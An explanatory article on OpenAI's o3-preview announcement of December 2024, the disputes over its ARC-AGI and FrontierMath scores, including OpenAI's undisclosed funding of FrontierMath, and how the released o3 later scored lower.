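# OpenAI's December 2024 o3 announcement, Zvi Mowshowitz's "o3, Oh My," and how the claims held up

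## December 2024: what OpenAI announced and what "o3, Oh My" said

OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024, in the last of twelve daily livestreams before Christmas. It showed test results well above those of any earlier model but did not release o3. OpenAI lists that day's item as an "o3 preview" and a call for safety researchers, who could apply for early access. The model that customers got as o3 on 16 April 2025 was a different one. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that sets puzzle tests for AI and had verified one of the December results, therefore calls the December version o3-preview.

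Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, published *o3, Oh My* on 30 December, ten days after the livestream. (The date appears in the list of links under *o3*, Zach Stein-Perlman's summary of the announcement on the forum LessWrong.) Most of the piece is other people's posts, with Mowshowitz's comments in between, so it is easy to mistake their opinions for his.

o3-preview was a reasoning model, which means a language model that its developers train by reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that turn out right, to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's account of its programming results, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), describes what this training adds: the model gets better at catching its own errors, splitting a problem into parts and trying another route when one fails. All that writing takes computing power. So does running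 the model many times on one question and keeping the commonest answer. Both count as test-time compute, the computing spent while a model answers, as opposed to the computing spent on training it. More of it generally buys a better score, and for that reason Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024), in *ARC Prize 2024*, argued that a score now belongs to a method together with its computing budget, and never to the method alone.

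### The puzzles and the mathematics problems

ARC-AGI-1 comes from the AI researcher François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough training data, and that a test should measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, in which one hidden rule turns the input into the output. The solver then gets a new input and has to draw the output, choosing its height, its width and the colour of every square. The current rules allow two attempts, and one wrong square fails an attempt.

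Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing* is a machine transcript of the livestream. During the stream, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, gave two puzzles to his hosts, Sam Altman (OpenAI's chief executive) and Mark Chen (its head of research). The first required putting a dark blue square in the empty space. The second required counting the coloured squares inside each yellow square and drawing a border of that width. Altman and Chen saw the rules at once, but Kamradt said no AI had yet solved the second puzzle. No two puzzles are supposed to share a rule, so there should be nothing to memorise.

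The 1,000 puzzles fall into four sets: 400 public ones for training, 400 harder public ones for evaluation, and two unpublished sets of 100. Contest programs that run offline are tested on the private set. Models that run on a company's own servers are tested on the semi-private set, so called because the puzzles have to be sent to those servers and might leak.

Human scores vary with who is tested. Chollet and colleagues report that two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private set. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and Lake (2024) tested 1,729 online workers, who averaged 76% on the public training puzzles and 64% on the public evaluation puzzles, although 790 of the 800 puzzles were each solved by at least one participant. Kamradt put human performance at 85%, which was also the target for ARC Prize's main award. A model that scores 87.5% is therefore above the online workers' averages but below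 both testers' scores.

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, launched FrontierMath in November 2024, six weeks before the o3 announcement, with funding from OpenAI that it did not disclose at the launch. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes hundreds of unpublished problems by more than 60 mathematicians. A computer checks the answers. These are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. About a quarter of the problems are at olympiad or advanced undergraduate level, half need graduate training and a quarter need research experience. None of the six models Epoch AI tried at the launch solved more than 2% of the problems.

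The mathematicians Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers had called the problems extremely hard, but they had looked at research-level ones. A model could in principle score 25% by solving only the easiest quarter, but Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI said that o3 had solved problems in all three tiers. The answer key also contained errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records a June 2026 correction of errors in 42% of the problems. These errors probably lowered models' scores overall, since a correct answer is marked wrong when the key is wrong.

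### The scores

The table compares the announced figures with those of o1, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, except on FrontierMath, where it uses the best earlier model. Most of the figures come from the charts that Simon Willison copied into his *Live blog* (2024) during the stream.

| Test | Content | Earlier score | o3-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, semi-private set | Grid puzzles | 32% | 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times the computing |
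| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | about 2% | 25.2% |
| Codeforces | Programming contests (a rating) | 1891 | 2727 |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science questions | 78.0% | 87.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 48.9% | 71.7% |
| AIME 2024 | Qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad | 83.3% | 96.7% |

For comparison with the GPQA figure, Chen said that an expert with a PhD gets about 70% in their own field. A Codeforces rating of 2727 would have placed o3 around 175th among the site's human competitors. Chen said that o3 often missed only one question on the AIME.

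Some of these scores came from more than one answer per problem. Chen said that the Codeforces and FrontierMath results used "aggressive" test-time settings, and OpenAI's FrontierMath chart had a dark bar at about 7% and a lighter one at about 25%, with no explanation of the shading. Stein-Perlman took the dark bar for the one-attempt score. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, contradicted that reading when he praised the 25.2% as pass@1, the share of problems solved when only one answer per problem counts. Mowshowitz quoted him without comment. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, notes that in OpenAI's charts for o1, solid bars stood for one answer and shaded bars for a majority vote among 64. If OpenAI kept to that convention, the fair comparison with the earlier best of 2% was about 7%, which is still more than three times as high but far below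 25%.

### Training on the training set

The dispute was over the ARC result. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet's report on the testing, disclosed in a short note that OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training and could not say how much difference it made.

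Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims about language models, set out the objection in *o3 "ARC AGI" postmortem megathread*. He accepted that the test was legitimate under its own rules, but thought OpenAI's presentation would lead an ordinary viewer to believe that the model had attempted the puzzles without prior training, from a few examples, as a person does. At the end of the ARC segment, one speaker said that OpenAI had been "targeting" the benchmark for a long time, and another cut in, apparently to say that the company had done nothing specific for it. Marcus attributed the denial to Altman and thought it added to the confusion. He also wanted to see a test of the same model without training on the ARC puzzles, and reported that Chollet publicly agreed. Without that test, he argued, nobody could compare the model with people.

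Marcus also complained about the charts, and on this he was plainly right. OpenAI's chart compared o3 with its own o1 series, whose best score was 32%, and left out other people's results. A team at MIT had scored 47.5% on the same semi-private set, and Jeremy Berman, an independent entrant, had scored 53.6%. The cheaper o3 run beat o1's best score by 44 points and Berman's by 22.

OpenAI's staff answered on social media. Rythm Garg wrote that the model was fully general, that the ARC puzzles made up a tiny fraction of its training data, and that the team had done no extra tuning for the test. When asked whether anyone had ARC in mind while training o3, Garg said no, which is hard to reconcile with "targeting". Another employee, Brandon McKinzie, said the prompt simply told the model to find the common rule, without any tricks. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, made fun of the outcry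 and then gave the best short reply to it, which was that scores had risen on the other benchmarks too.

Mowshowitz mostly took OpenAI's side. He argued that the puzzles are good data, that a developer has no reason to leave them out, and that people also practise for tests they want to do well on. He added that the previous record holders had trained on far more, so o3's use of 300 puzzles and a one-line instruction was if anything to its credit. Chollet and colleagues confirm that earlier entries trained heavily. They describe contest entries that drew on a collection of 400,000 artificial ARC-like puzzles, and the team with the top private-set score, 55.5%, trained on the public evaluation puzzles and then on each hidden puzzle's examples during the test. Mowshowitz granted that a model that needed no such practice would be more impressive, and he thought the real grievance was about presentation.

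Training on these puzzles is different from seeing the test. Chollet made the training set for test-takers to use. The 2019 paper assumes that they all have access to all of it, and none of its puzzles recur in the evaluation sets. A model that had memorised 300 training rules would still not know the answer to any semi-private puzzle. It could, however, learn how a grid looks as rows of digits, or that the rules tend to involve symmetry, counting, and objects that move until they touch. Chollet doubted in 2019 that such practice would help people much, but it may well help a language model a great deal. So the accusation of cheating fails, but Marcus was right to ask for a baseline, and OpenAI never provided one for this model. ARC Prize later reported that OpenAI had not directly trained the released o3 on ARC-AGI, but that model can't serve as the baseline because it differed in other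 ways as well.

### Grid size

A separate doubt was about what the puzzles measure in language models. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, Mike Bober-Irizar sorted the 400 public evaluation puzzles by the number of squares in their example grids. Models before o3 did well on small puzzles and badly above roughly 512 squares, while o3 did well up to perhaps 4,096. Most puzzles have around 1,024 squares, so a model that can handle more than that suddenly has most of the test within reach, even if it reasons no better. In data from LeGris and colleagues, people find large grids no harder than small ones.

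The likely reason is that a person sees a picture, whereas the model gets a string of digits in which two vertically touching squares may be dozens of characters apart. To test this, Bober-Irizar took 39 puzzles that o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, had solved on the first try, and doubled every row and column. This left each puzzle's rule unchanged, but o1-mini solved only 8 of the enlarged versions.

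That is good evidence about o1-mini but weaker evidence about o3, which Bober-Irizar had no access to. One could also object that a general intelligence should be able to handle a bigger grid. But if the argument is even partly right, ARC-AGI-1 had understated the reasoning of earlier models and then overstated o3's advance on them. Mowshowitz took the argument seriously. He wrote that perhaps most of o3's success came from being able to process the whole puzzle at once, which would be a smaller general leap.

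### What Chollet concluded, and how o3 might have worked

Writing for ARC Prize, Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. He said brute computing did not explain it, because giving GPT-4 more computing power could not have produced these scores. He also said o3 was not AGI (artificial general intelligence). It failed on some very easy puzzles and, even at the highest setting, could not solve about 9% of the public evaluation set. He expected that o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor then in preparation, while a smart person would still score over 95%.

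Chollet also speculated about how o3 works. He described an ordinary language model as a store of small programs. A prompt retrieves one and runs it, and the model fails when no stored program fits. o3, he suggested, could get past this limit by building a new program from old pieces. It would search through many possible chains of thought, with a second model judging which looked promising, much as the game-playing system AlphaZero searches through moves. He thought the tens of millions of tokens (word fragments) that a single puzzle could consume were a sign of this kind of search.

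Lambert thought the search was unnecessary. He believed o3 was o1 with more reinforcement learning, probably on a larger base model, and that the huge token counts came from running it many times and taking a vote. ARC Prize's table supports this. The larger run used 5.7 billion tokens on 100 puzzles with 1,024 samples each, or about 56,000 tokens per sample. The smaller run used 33.5 million tokens with 6 samples each, also about 56,000 per sample. So nearly all the extra computing went into more attempts of the same length rather than a deeper search within each one.

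OpenAI's statements fit this too. On the day of the announcement, its researcher Nat McAleese described o1 as "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and o3 as the result of scaling that training up. Two months later, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reported that an early version of o3 had learned to check its work on hard problems by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its output with that of the fast one, a routine no one had designed for it. Some selection still happened outside the model. For each problem in the 2024 informatics olympiad, OpenAI drew 1,024 samples and submitted the 50 that had used the most computing. None of this settles how the ARC runs chose their final answers, but it gives little reason to think they relied on an AlphaZero-style search. Mowshowitz, writing before that paper was published, also thought it highly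 plausible that o3 was deeply similar to o1, only better.

### Mowshowitz's own verdicts

On ARC, Mowshowitz's heading says that the test has fallen "but for now only kinda". His main reservation was money. The 87.5% run cost thousands of dollars per puzzle and went far over the leaderboard's spending limit. (The 75.7% run stayed within it and took first place, a distinction that he does not draw very clearly.)

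"o3, Oh My" discusses AGI under the heading "This is Almost Certainly Not AGI". Some people had claimed that o3 was AGI, including a member of OpenAI's preparedness team who later deleted the post. Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI would have been communicating very differently if it thought it had AGI. He also expected models of this type to be much stronger in mathematics and programming than elsewhere, because a computer can check the answers that training rewards in those fields. He found it plausible that o3 had reached the level of AGI in coding alone, which he considered the most important ability because overall AGI would probably follow soon after. He added that a model as good at most tasks as o3 was at coding or mathematics would be AGI. A commenter objected that even such a model would lack long-term memory, continuous learning and any proven ability to handle messy, open-ended work.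 The objection is strong, because contest problems and well-specified software repairs are a small part of even a programmer's job, and the announcement included few other coding tests. Mowshowitz's predictions about programmers' jobs, prices and the pace of progress depend on the same generous reading of those results.

Mowshowitz was most critical of the safety testing, which was starting after training had finished. He thanked OpenAI for inviting outside researchers, but remarked that standards had fallen so low that he was happy to hear of any testing at all. He endorsed a warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a veteran writer on AI risk, that a company training a model this capable on internet-connected computers should test it continuously during training. Mowshowitz thought the chance that training o3 this way was safe had been above 90%, and that one could reasonably claim above 99%, but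 he did not think anyone could claim 99.9%. He saw malicious users as the more immediate threat, since determined people had eventually got round the safeguards on every earlier frontier model. He still urged safety researchers to apply for early access.

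## January to March 2025: OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath and the first doubts about the 25% score

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, owned the problems and had most of the solutions. Hardly anyone who watched the December livestream knew this. The first four versions of Epoch AI's paper on the benchmark named no funder. The fifth came out on 20 December, about seven hours before the livestream, according to meemi, a LessWrong user who later checked the times. In that version, Epoch AI thanked OpenAI for "support in creating the benchmark". This wording could have meant money, advice or computer time, and it did not reveal that OpenAI had the answers.

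The FrontierMath section of "o3, Oh My" does not mention the funding either. Mowshowitz quotes Nat McAleese of OpenAI, who called ARC and FrontierMath "strongly guaranteed uncontaminated", meaning that the test problems could not have been in the model's training data. ARC Prize had verified the ARC score, but OpenAI ran FrontierMath itself, on its own copy of the problems, so readers had only OpenAI's word that FrontierMath was uncontaminated.

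### The mathematicians' complaint

In mid-January 2025, meemi wrote on LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know OpenAI was involved, even after the o3 announcement. Epoch AI had asked them to sign confidentiality agreements and to keep their problems out of email and online editors, and meemi believed most of them took this to mean that only Epoch AI would hold the problems and run the tests.

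*Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, another LessWrong post from the same week, puts the contributors' pay at roughly $300 to $1,000 and argues that some would have refused the work if they had known who would receive it. Some worried about AI safety and did not want to help a company build stronger models. meemi added a smaller grievance, that people often accept less money from a nonprofit than they would from OpenAI. One contributor, however, did not feel deceived, and replied that the project had obviously had an industry sponsor from the start and that OpenAI was the natural guess. This mathematician had drafted an email withdrawing from the project but never sent it, and was glad in hindsight to have stayed.

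Tamay Besiroglu apologised on Epoch AI's behalf. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes him as saying that Epoch AI should have pushed harder to be open, particularly with the mathematicians. Meyer (2025) reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that Besiroglu also said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the funding earlier.

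A few days later, Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. It had asked before the November launch and got permission only in time for the o3 announcement. But the agreement had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying for the work. So OpenAI's terms explain why Epoch AI didn't name it publicly, but Epoch AI was mostly responsible for not warning the mathematicians.

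### The terms

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns all of them. It has the statements and solutions for all but a holdout set of 50 problems, for which it gets only the statements. A holdout set is for testing a model on problems whose solutions its developer has never had. Epoch AI may test any company's models on FrontierMath and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. OpenAI had also commissioned a harder set, which became Tier 4.

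In January, a month after OpenAI announced the 25% score, the holdout set that might have been used to check the score was still not ready. Epoch AI's staff had also described the set inconsistently. Besiroglu said in December that it had independent funding, and in January he wrote as if it already existed. At about the same time, Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said his team was still developing it. The clarification then confirmed that OpenAI would own the holdout problems too.

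The promise not to train on FrontierMath was verbal. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* called for future agreements to be in writing and to cover other uses of the problems as well as training.

### What access could do for a score

Few people, even among the critics, thought OpenAI had simply trained the model on the answers, which would have ruined a test it had paid for. The critics worried about subtler uses.

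One use of the answer key is to choose between versions of a model. A developer tries many changes to a model's training, and with the key it can run every version on FrontierMath and keep the one that scores best. Part of the resulting gain is luck. If a model's true success rate is 25%, chance will typically move its score on 180 problems by about three points. Picking the luckiest of ten equally good versions would therefore add roughly five points, far less than the jump from 2% to 25%. Any further gain would be real improvement on problems of this kind, but rival companies had no answer key to help them achieve it.

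OpenAI could also have tuned the scaffold, the software around a model in a test (its prompts, tools, token limits and way of combining attempts). Or its staff could have studied the style of the problems, written or bought similar ones, and trained on those, which would arguably have kept the promise. Gary Marcus had something like this in mind when he told Meyer's colleague at Fortune that OpenAI should disclose whether it had used "data augmentation techniques" on the material. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* adds a more technical hypothesis, without claiming that it happened. If o3 used a second model to judge its chains of thought, as Chollet had speculated, hard problems with known solutions would be a good way to check that judge.

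There is no public evidence that OpenAI did any of these things with o3. meemi had heard second-hand that the company used the problems for validation. After McAleese wrote that FrontierMath data had not guided the development of o1 or o3 "at all", meemi said the rumour was mistaken if he was telling the truth. His denial is more believable because, by meemi's account, work on the problems began only around September 2024, which left little time to use them to steer a model announced in December. However, OpenAI did watch some benchmarks during development. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Rythm Garg said that people at the company saw ARC as one of many tests useful for monitoring progress. Tests often influence a model this way without anyone training on them, but Garg was not talking about FrontierMath. OpenAI certainly used a powerful scaffold, but this doesn't show that it had tuned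 the scaffold on these problems.

### Could anyone vouch for the 25%?

Glazer believed the score was legitimate. He thought OpenAI had not trained on the problems and had no incentive to lie about its internal results. According to The Decoder, he also said that Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model itself on the holdout set.

The economist Paul Romer, a Nobel laureate, thought this naive. A scientist caught lying loses their career, but Romer argued in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that a company racing to dominate a market needs a lie to last only until it has won. He also criticized the holdout set because OpenAI would have the 50 problem statements and could find mathematicians to solve them, just as Epoch AI could.

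The first point describes a motive, but there is no evidence that anyone acted on it. The second is correct, and it means the holdout set protects better against carelessness than against fraud. Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never allow an independent assessment of o3. Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April but never tested o3-preview, so the December score did not get the check Glazer had wanted.

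Epoch AI does not seem to have published a holdout comparison for o3 or o3-mini, but it has published some for later OpenAI models in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. If access to the solutions had inflated scores, the models should have done better on the problems in the third column than on those in the fourth.

| Model | Problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where it did not |
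|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 | 5 of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 | 10 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

Only the last row shows a lower score on the held-out problems, which is the suspicious direction, and with 53 of those problems a ten-point gap could easily be chance. On Tier 4 the models did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen, perhaps because those happened to be easier. Romer's objection does not apply to Tier 4, because OpenAI lacks even the statements of the 20 held-out problems. These results can't rule out that OpenAI exploited its access for o3-preview, an earlier model, but they make it less likely that it did so habitually.

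Epoch AI now discloses much more about the arrangement. Its benchmark page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, carries a notice that OpenAI funded the work and has exclusive access to part of it, with a link to a conflict-of-interest statement. On its *Funders* page, Epoch AI also lists OpenAI's later payments, including one for the 2026 audit of FrontierMath, and commits to disclosing all industry sponsorship and data-access agreements.

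### The o3-mini gap

Another doubt arose after OpenAI released o3-mini to the public on 31 January 2025. The model was a smaller, cheaper relative of o3 with three levels of reasoning effort. OpenAI (2025) reported that at the highest level, with a tool for running Python programs, o3-mini solved over 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt, more than o3-preview's announced score. OpenAI called the figures provisional. When Epoch AI ran o3-mini at the same level of effort in its own scaffold, the model solved 11%.

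Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold or more test-time compute, or that the gap might come from the problems, since OpenAI had used an earlier set of 180 and Epoch AI the full 290. The difference in problems cannot explain the whole gap by itself. A score of 32% on 180 problems means about 58 solved. If the 290 included all of those and the model had failed every added problem, it would still have scored 20%.

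Glazer later gave better evidence in a LessWrong comment. He wrote that he had the reasoning traces from OpenAI's high-scoring run and that they were extremely long. By his account, the model argued with itself, caught its own errors fairly well, and backtracked until it found a solution it was confident in. This suggests that test-time compute accounts for much of the high score, though Glazer still did not know OpenAI's exact settings and thought that tools or majority voting might also have helped. He noted that the o3-mini announcement, like the two-bar o3 chart, had included one score of 10% or less and another of 25% or more. Epoch AI's 11% is close to the lower score, so the two organisations did not necessarily disagree about the model. Glazer was fairly sure that no customer could run the model the way OpenAI had for its headline score.

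### Matolcsi's case against over-updating

David Matolcsi, a former silver medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), wrote in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* (2025) that he and others had read too much into the scores. He works at the European AI Office but was writing in a personal capacity. He recalls that the 25% score badly frightened him, and that when he asked Glazer about it the next day, Glazer was shocked too. Glazer expected o3 to win an IMO gold medal easily.

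By March, Matolcsi could try o3-mini, whose announced FrontierMath scores were about as good as o3-preview's. To his knowledge, it could not solve a single recent IMO problem. On problems from KöMaL, a Hungarian school competition, it did somewhat worse than he had done in ninth grade. One of them asks whether a grasshopper can visit every positive integer exactly once while also making a jump of every positive integer length exactly once. It can, but o3-mini kept getting even the yes-or-no answer wrong. Four ninth-graders and an eighth-grader had solved it in December.

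Matolcsi thinks this is because FrontierMath requires only a final answer, whereas the olympiad and most of a mathematician's work require proofs. He had helped to choose problems for contests with numerical answers and had found it surprisingly hard to make them creative. In such contests, he says, the main idea is often obvious to anyone who has seen enough similar problems, and the hard part is calculating correctly. He suspected that many FrontierMath problems were like this despite their authors' efforts. OpenAI's figures seemed to fit, because o3-mini had solved more than 28% of the hardest tier and only slightly more overall. Such similar scores would be odd if the tiers measured mathematical depth, but could be explained if each tier contained a similar share of problems that needed knowledge and few ideas.

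Epoch AI's results fit this last step less well. Epoch found that o3-mini, at medium effort, did much better on the easiest tier than on the other two. Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* quotes a tally by Glazer in which 40% of the problems that models had solved came from Tier 1, 50% from Tier 2 and 10% from Tier 3. Given the sizes of the tiers, models were about four times as likely to solve a Tier 1 problem as a Tier 3 problem, so the tiers did track difficulty. But Glazer also said that most of the Tier 3 solutions, and many in Tier 2, came from heuristic shortcuts rather than real mathematical understanding, which is close to what Matolcsi had suspected.

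Matolcsi had used the ordinary chat window, with a few attempts per problem, and acknowledged that OpenAI might get much more out of the model. After Glazer described the long reasoning traces, Matolcsi added a note asking people to read the post with that in mind, since he had not expected extra time to help so much. This weakens his comparison considerably. By Epoch AI's measurement, the o3-mini that failed on the grasshopper problem was closer to the version that scored 11% than to the one that scored 32%, and nobody had shown that the 32% version would also fail.

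Matolcsi's argument that outsiders can learn little from the score still holds. He said that if the next model got 60%, he wouldn't be able to tell whether it had started to reason like a researcher or had only advanced from eighth-grade to ninth-grade proofs, and he doubted that many mathematicians could. The first public sample problem had contained a nonsensical formula for four months before he reported it, and he was apparently the first to do so. The problem's author agreed that the scores were hard to translate into ordinary mathematical ability, and added that FrontierMath problems vary greatly in how easily a model can guess the answer. Glazer was no longer sure that keeping the problems secret was worth the trouble. He suggested that a future test might use 30 new problems a month, with every model tried on them at once before they were published.

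## April 2025: the released o3 scored lower, and what the December scores had cost

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. It scored lower than o3-preview had in December on every test in the table below. Epoch AI measured the new FrontierMath score, and the new ARC figures come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). The other April figures come from the charts in OpenAI's *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (2025).

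| Test | o3-preview | Released o3 | Known differences between the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 25.2% | about 10% | 180 problems in December; 290, with a harder mix, in April |
| ARC-AGI-1, semi-private set | 75.7% and 87.5% | 41% (low effort) and 53% (medium effort) | 6 and 1,024 samples per puzzle in December |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.7% | 83.3% | None stated |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 69.1% | April's score covers 477 of the 500 tasks |
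| Codeforces (a rating) | 2727 | 2706 | Voting among several answers in December; use of a terminal in April |
| AIME 2024 | 96.7% | 91.6% | None stated |

Most of these gaps are small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the difference there is one or two problems. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the safety report on the two models, reports that a version of the released o3 trained not to refuse requests scored 71% on SWE-bench, almost the December figure. The release post also reports that o3 scored 98.4% on the 2025 AIME, but the model could run Python programs during that test, and OpenAI warns against comparing such scores with those of models without tools.

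The large falls came on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-1, the two tests behind most of December's excitement. The text of OpenAI's release post mentions neither.

### Why the ARC score fell

The released o3 was a different model from o3-preview, and ARC Prize lists four other changes. The released model accepts images, while o3-preview handled only text. It has less test-time compute available. OpenAI did not train it directly on ARC puzzles, although some probably reached its training data because they are public. OpenAI also tuned it for chat and other products.

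In December, Nathan Lambert of Interconnects had predicted that customers would get less computing than o3-preview had used. He expected most to get somewhere between one pass through a problem and a vote among ten, and thought nothing like 1,024 samples would reach ordinary subscribers for a long time. But the number of samples probably doesn't explain the whole fall in the score. Going from 6 samples to 1,024 had gained o3-preview about 12 points, or 1.6 points per doubling. At that rate, going from six samples to one would lower the score by about four points. The true loss could be much larger, because voting usually helps most with the first few samples, but the gap between 75.7% and 53% is 23 points. Shorter reasoning, a weaker model and the lack of practice on ARC puzzles are all plausible causes of the rest. Nobody outside OpenAI can separate them without a version of o3-preview that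 wasn't trained on those puzzles.

The 41% and 53% scores were at low and medium effort. ARC Prize also tested o3 at high effort, but the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, and most of the other runs failed or timed out. It got 82% of those 37 right. ARC Prize refused to treat this as a score because the puzzles that came back first were the easier ones, and the missing puzzles tended to be those that models at lower settings also failed. With about 30 correct answers and 63 puzzles missing, the full score could have been anywhere from 30% to 93%. The medium run had a milder version of this problem, with seven puzzles that never came back and that ARC Prize marked wrong. ARC Prize's later leaderboard results put both o3 at high effort and o3-pro, a version that reasons for longer, at about 60%, a little above the medium score but still below the December one.

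The released o3 was still the strongest publicly available model that ARC Prize had tested. At medium effort it beat o1's best score by 21 points, which would have seemed a big advance to someone who had ignored the December announcement.

### ARC-AGI-2 and Chollet's forecast

On ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize had introduced in March, the released o3 scored 1.9% at low effort and 2.9% at medium. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on the new test, treats anything below 5% as noise. The test's puzzles often combine several rules, have a rule that changes with the context, or use symbols whose meaning the solver has to work out from the examples. They also tend to have larger grids. Mike Bober-Irizar had found that language models do badly on large grids even when the rule is easy, so a low score may reflect grid size as well as weak reasoning.

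The paper also gives reasons to discount ARC-AGI-1. In the 2020 contest, the entries together solved 49% of the private puzzles, mostly by brute-force search through possible programs. About half of ARC-AGI-1 may therefore have been solvable by methods that have little to do with intelligence.

In December, Chollet had forecast that o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, even with high compute. The released o3 did score below 30%, but his forecast was about o3-preview, which has no full official score on the finished test. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* reported March estimates of 4% for the cheaper configuration of o3-preview and no more than 20% for the expensive one. If these are roughly right, Chollet's forecast was correct by a wide margin.

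Chollet also forecast that a smart person would score over 95% without training. ARC Prize tested 407 people, who on average solved 66% of the puzzles they attempted. Each puzzle in the final set was solved by at least two people within two attempts. These figures don't refute his forecast, which was about smart people rather than average ones, but they don't confirm it either.

### FrontierMath and the 25% claim

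Epoch AI published its results for the released o3 on 18 April. o3 was then OpenAI's best general model, and it solved about 10% of FrontierMath, the test that had helped build its reputation. Megan Crouse of TechRepublic reported that two of OpenAI's cheaper models, o3-mini and o4-mini, scored higher. She put o4-mini, a smaller model released on the same day as o3, at between 15% and 19%.

Epoch AI gave the same three explanations for the gap as it had for o3-mini's. One was that the problems differed, and they had become harder on average. In December, 25% of the problems were in the easiest tier, 50% in the middle one and 25% in the hardest. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* gives the split for the full benchmark as 20%, 40% and 40%.

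By a rough calculation, the harder mix of problems would account for about three of the fifteen missing points. This assumes that o3-preview's correct answers were spread over the tiers as in Glazer's tally for models in general, with 40% from the easiest tier, 50% from the middle and 10% from the hardest. A model that scored 25% on the old mix would then score about 22% on the new one. Most of the remaining drop would have to come from differences in the model, the scaffold or the computing power used.

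A TechCrunch report that BusinessGhana republished concludes that OpenAI had not exactly lied in December. It quotes Mark Chen's remark about aggressive settings and says the lower score in OpenAI's chart matched Epoch AI's result. The conclusion seems fair. The lower score was about 7%, on an easier set of problems, so the released o3 did at least as well as that score suggested it would.

But OpenAI had not labelled the bars, so hardly anyone could have known which one to expect. Second Thoughts interpreted them differently from Lambert, as one run with 6 tries per problem and another with 1,000, apparently by analogy with the ARC results.

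Besiroglu said the 25.2% was pass@1, which a reader would naturally take to mean that the model had tried each problem once. The remark may still have been literally true, since a system that writes hundreds of drafts and submits the most common answer submits only one.

The comparison with 2% was also unequal, because Epoch AI had not given the earlier models such aggressive settings. According to Willison's notes, Sam Altman ended the livestream by saying that OpenAI planned to release o3-mini in late January and the full o3 soon after. A viewer would assume that the full o3 was the model in the charts. Chen's remark was accurate, but the presentation as a whole encouraged people to expect a product that OpenAI never sold under that name.

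OpenAI was more open in April. Wenda Zhou, a member of its technical staff, said on the release livestream that the company had optimised the new o3 for speed and real-world use, so its benchmark results might differ from December's. He thought it was a much better model, partly because people would get answers sooner. Most users would probably agree, since o3 typically answers in under a minute, according to the release post, while o3-preview took almost 14 minutes per puzzle to score 87.5%.

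### What the December ARC scores cost

The 87.5% run used 5.7 billion tokens on 100 puzzles, or 57 million per puzzle. o3-preview never had a price per token, so ARC Prize has estimated the run's cost three times, each time using the price of another OpenAI model.

| Model whose price ARC Prize borrowed | Price per million tokens | 75.7% run, per puzzle | 87.5% run, per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
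| o1 (December 2024) | $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| o1-pro (from 24 March 2025) | $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| o3-pro (from 10 December 2025) | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

In December 2024, ARC Prize published costs only for the cheaper runs, at OpenAI's request. To estimate the cost of the expensive run on the 400 public puzzles, Willison multiplied the cheaper run's $6,677 by 172, the stated ratio of computing, and got about $1.15 million. That was roughly double the right answer at the same price per token, because the expensive run used only about 86 times as many tokens as the cheaper one, by ARC Prize's counts.

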